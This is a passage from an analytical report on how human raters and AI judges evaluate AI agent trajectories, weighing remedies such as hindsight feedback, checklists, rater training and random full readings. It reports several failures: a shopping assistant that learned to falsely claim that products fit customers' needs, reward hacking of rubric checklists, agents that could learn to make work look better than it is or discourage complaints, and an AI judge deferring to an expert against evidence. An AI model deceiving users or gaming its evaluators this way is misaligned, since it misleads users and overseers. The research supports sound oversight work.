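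Extra raters don't help if they all lack the same evidence. Running one AI judge several times produces more ratings, but those ratings share the same mistakes. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three judgements by the same model, which tripled the time and brought no measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three judgements flagged the run. Im's judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

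Raters also stop being independent once they see somebody else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that was told that an expert had found a data migration unsuccessful. The judge queried the database and found strong evidence that the migration had worked, but deferred to the expert and marked it as a failure. The students in Shore and colleagues' study did much the same when they gave peer ratings more weight than errors they had just counted. Developers can avoid this by recording each rater's verdict before showing that rater anyone else's.

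Evaluators also have to divide raters' time between covering more trajectories and getting more ratings of each one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to get statistically significant comparisons between AI systems. For rare failures, covering more trajectories is probably better, because ten ratings of one trajectory can't reveal failures in the nine others that raters could have read instead.

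### Tests, users and experts

An employer asks peers and recruits for ratings because they see work the manager misses. An AI agent has no colleagues in that sense, but automatic tests, users and specialists can help in a similar way, though only if each provides information the rater lacks.

Im's simplest check took one fact from the database log, whether the agent had changed the database, and compared it with whether the task called for a change. It needed no AI model and caught all 11 forbidden changes. Without the policy document, the strongest AI judge missed six of them. With the document, it caught all 11 but also marked as failures most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

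The check works only if someone knows beforehand whether a change is allowed, which a benchmark specifies but a live service usually doesn't. It would also pass an agent that refunded the wrong amount, because it checks only whether a refund was due and whether one occurred. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four types but none of the other two, which were invented promises and unnecessary lookups made instead of reading the refund policy. The AI judge that checked every step caught all the unnecessary lookups, so the two methods together covered more than either did alone.

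Users learn things that neither a test nor a rater can see. After SharpInsight failed to deliver an answer, the user's next message repeated the request 51.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% after a success. When a session ended in failure, users retried the same request in the next session 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% otherwise. Logs of technical failures flagged only six of the 55 sessions in which Ren and Ahn's system found some problem.

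User behaviour is easy to misread, though. People came back within a week after 79.1% of failures but only 60.4% of successes, apparently because many still needed the answer. Rewarding the agent when users returned would therefore have favoured failure. Some users never return, and Ren and Ahn treat those outcomes as unknown because people who fail silently tend to leave first. Training on user behaviour could also teach an agent to discourage complaints, since the incentive is the same as for hiding an error message, but this is a guess.

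Specialists matter most where ordinary raters and AI judges can't assess the content. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. An expert's time is better spent on the aspects where agreement was lowest. For trajectories, this suggests asking a security engineer to rate the steps that change permissions rather than the whole trajectory.

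Different kinds of feedback can also provide information that the others miss during training. In a simple grid world, *MAVRL* (2026) found that ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the area around it, while stop signals identified unsafe places. Training on several kinds of feedback together closely recovered the true rewards. A grid world is very different from a 150-step trajectory, so this result supports combining kinds of feedback but doesn't show how much it would help with long trajectories.

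### Waiting for the outcome

If the engineer skipped a security check, a rating given after the break-in would be more accurate than one given in December. Employers can rarely wait that long, but an AI developer can sometimes simulate what happens next. In hindsight feedback, raters see a simulated outcome before they rate.

*RLHS* tested this with shopping assistants. The assistant had access to the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Training on immediate ratings taught one assistant to claim that products met the customer's needs when none did. In the alternative method, a language model played the customer and was told whether the purchase met the requirement before giving its preference. The simulated outcome did not depend on the assistant's claims, so training gave the assistant no incentive to exaggerate.

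In one study, 200 people shopped with an assistant trained one way or the other. They rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and positive for a suitable one, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
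| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost identical ratings before the outcome, although one was much worse. This is the best direct evidence that a remedy for partial observation can improve what an AI system learns. But a language model supplied the training feedback, and whether the purchase was good depended on a single fact, such as a television's resolution. To simulate the engineer's skipped check, somebody would have to think of including an attack.

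Waiting until the end of the task can also improve judgements of individual steps. Liu and colleagues had AI models score each action in simulated household trajectories, which averaged 17 actions. One model, JEV, was first shown each trajectory only up to the action being scored. Adding the action's immediate result moved actions by an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking, and showing the whole trajectory moved them by 3.30. In one trajectory, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. JEV at first scored putting the cold mug away at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. After it was shown the whole trajectory, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76.

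A change in ranking isn't necessarily an improvement, so Liu and colleagues used JEV's scores to train a small agent, varying both what they showed JEV and what they asked it. The table shows how often the trained agent completed household tasks.

| What JEV saw | "Did this action help?" | "Will the task succeed?" |
|---|---|---|
| The record up to the action | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| The whole record | 82.9% | 69.3% |

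An earlier paper reported 72.8% from training on outcomes alone. Seeing the whole record helped only when combined with the right question. If the question is whether the task will succeed and the ending is visible, every action in a trajectory gets nearly the same answer, so the scores hardly distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

JEV is a model, and the tasks allowed at most 30 actions. People might gain less from hindsight, because later events can distort their view of earlier work, as the good lectures did in the 1986 experiment. A rater who knows that a task failed may blame a step that was sensible at the time. It would be safer to ask raters for a provisional judgement before revealing the ending, and to keep both that judgement and the final one.

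### Checklists in place of one overall score

A checklist breaks a rating into smaller questions. Definitions and examples on the form improved accuracy in the laboratory, but raters who had not seen the work could still guess. A checklist for trajectories therefore has to cover what matters and ask only questions that raters can answer from the evidence they have.

Ren and Ahn gave their AI judges a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer reached a conclusion, and calculated the score by a fixed rule. The same models also gave 259 answers an overall mark from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variance due to differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges, was 0.81 for overall marks and 0.86 for checklist scores. For whole sessions, the models either chose a label such as "struggled" or reported specific events, such as the user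 repeating a request, which a rule converted into a label. Kappa was 0.63 for labels the models chose and 0.81 for labels produced by the rule.

These gains in agreement are useful, but some of the increase in the first figure may come from how the checklist was made. Ren and Ahn excluded two of the eight questions because the models disagreed on them too often. Those two questions were whether the answer followed the user's constraints and whether it covered every part of the request, and users presumably care a great deal about both. Both judges also came from the same developer, so they may make the same errors.

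The question about contradictions was among the six that passed the agreement test when the model judges read extracts, but the full text later gave almost the opposite result. Ren and Ahn plan to compare the judges with human ratings next.

It is still unclear whether checklists make people's ratings of trajectories more accurate. The students in Hu and colleagues' study marked every checklist item and agreed closely, but no second group gave overall marks for comparison.

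Training an agent on a checklist also changes what the checklist measures. An agent that gets a point for including a summary may learn to write an empty one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training runs in which systems learned similar shortcuts, many based on particular words or templates. A checklist used in training therefore needs regular comparison with full readings of the trajectories, though a yearly appraisal form may not need such regular checks.

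### Training raters and holding them to account

Frame-of-reference training needs practice examples with known correct ratings. These are easier to produce for AI agents than for workplaces, because a developer can plant a fault in a trajectory, let the rater look for it, and then show where it was. Nobody has reported a controlled test of this training for people who rate trajectories.

The closest evidence comes from *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), in which seven graduate students in psychology and related programmes rated chatbots' replies to people with mental-health concerns. They then attended a workshop about their disagreements and rated again. Six matched the experts' ratings 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points more often the second time. The seventh did worse, and the researchers excluded that rater. The study had no untrained group, so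 some of the improvement may reflect practice, as in Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' study.

Training on planted faults may also prepare raters poorly for real ones. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk, all 13 failures that the automatic checks found occurred because the agent stopped too early. The AI judge that checked every step flagged six of these, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. The real agent often ended with a reply that sounded like a solution, which the planted versions never did. Rater training should include failures that agents produced themselves.

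In laboratory studies, requiring raters to justify their ratings improved the ratings, but also pushed them towards what the audience seemed to want. This remedy depends on somebody checking the justification against the work. That should be easier for trajectories than for an engineer's year of work, because a rater can cite a step by number and a reviewer can open it.

Research teams already use versions of this. In Pisupati and colleagues' study, a senior annotator periodically reviewed the raters' decisions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) required a written reason for the highest and lowest scores on some of its scales. Neither study measured whether these practices made ratings more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' study, students wrote a reason for every judgement and still chose the same step only 40% of the time, though they might have agreed even less without that requirement.

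Written reasons can also give false reassurance. Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed 41 invented promises, and in 11 of those cases it mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. A reviewer who checked only that the explanation referred to the evidence would have approved those 11 judgments.

### A few full readings and many cheap ratings

Schools got a more reliable score from one full lesson observation and three short ones than from two full ones. A developer can similarly combine full and partial views by collecting cheap ratings of every trajectory and having people read a random sample in full.

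Suppose quick ratings pass 90% of 2,000 trajectories. The developer then chooses 100 of them at random for people to read in full. The readers pass 60% of this sample, while the quick ratings had passed 88%. The quick pass rate was 28 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all 2,000 is 90% minus 28 points, or 62%. Because the sample is random, this correction works on average even if the quick ratings are badly biased.

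Kim works out how many full readings such a design needs, using AI judges for the cheap ratings. Let *n** be the number of full readings that would give the desired precision without any cheap ratings, and *N* the number of cheap ratings. *R*² is the squared correlation between the full ratings and the best prediction of them from the cheap ones. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the number of full readings is

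*n* = *N* × (1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n** − *R*²)

If *n** is 200, *N* is 2,000 and *R*² is 0.70, then *n* is 600/9.3, or about 65. With the quick ratings added, 65 full readings give as precise an estimate as 200 would alone. However many quick ratings the developer adds, matching that precision still takes at least 200 × 0.30, or 60, full readings.

An *R*² of 0.70 requires a correlation of about 0.84, which would be hard to reach from a partial view. The developer needs 154 full readings if the correlation is 0.5, and all 200 if there is no correlation. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. If wins and losses were evenly balanced, that agreement rate would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37, and the developer would need 176 full readings. The paper proposes using only the cheap labels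 that seem likely to match human judgement.

Developers can also reduce the number of full readings by concentrating them where cheap ratings are least informative. In one of Kim's examples, *R*² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan is to read 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total, compared with about 101 at a uniform rate. The saving is small, so a developer who doesn't know where the cheap ratings are least informative loses little by sampling evenly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing body of work on combining human and AI ratings in this way, and extends it to cases where earlier results determine which comparisons come next.

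The method estimates an average, which isn't enough for training. Subtracting 28 points from every quick rating doesn't change the agent's incentives. A faked success that looks identical to a real one in the quick view still gets the same reward. The full readings have to change the rewards of individual trajectories or be used to train a model to recognise what the quick raters miss.

The size of the correction is still a useful warning. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the average quick rating estimates how good the work looks, and the corrected average estimates how good it is, assuming that the full readings are accurate. If the gap between the two grows from 5 points to 28 during training, the agent is probably learning to make its work look better than it is. To detect this, the developer needs new full readings at each stage, because the agent's behavior has changed since the first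 gap was measured.

### The remedies compared

Most of the direct tests used AI judges, so applying their results to human raters is partly an inference. The verdicts in the last column reflect this.

| Remedy | Workplace evidence | Condition it needs | AI evidence | Verdict for human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing more | Somewhat more accurate ratings | The log holds the evidence and the rater looks for it | AI judges found hidden faults in full logs, but passed forbidden actions in full transcripts | Carries over, given clear instructions |
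| Random full readings | Fair picture of usual work, poor at finding rare failures | The agent can't predict them and readers recognise faults | Developers run audits, but nobody has tested unpredictability | Probably carries over (inference) |
| Several independent raters | Personal views partly cancel out | Raters make different mistakes | People agree well on success and less on causes; copies of one AI judge share errors | Carries over for personal errors, not for missing evidence |
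| Other vantage points | Modest differences in what each group knows | The other source has evidence the rater lacks | A simple check of the log caught all 11 forbidden changes | Carries over, and may work better than at work |
| Waiting for outcomes | Little direct evidence; later work can distort memory | The outcome can be observed or simulated, and the agent can't influence what raters see of it | Better purchases in a study of 200 people; better step scores in short tasks | Promising where outcomes are clear |
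| Checklists | More accurate ratings in the laboratory | Questions cover what matters and the rater can answer them | More agreement between two AI judges of one product | Probably helps consistency; accuracy unknown |
| Rater training | More accurate ratings in the laboratory | Practice examples with known correct ratings | Small gains on chatbot replies, without an untrained group | Probably carries over (inference) |
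| Accountability | More accurate ratings, or more generous ones if the audience wants them | Somebody checks the reasons against the log | Used in practice, but not tested | Unproven |
| Mixing full and cheap ratings | More reliable scores from one full and three short observations | Random full readings, and cheap ratings that predict them | A formula shows when it saves readings | Sound for averages, but doesn't correct individual rewards |
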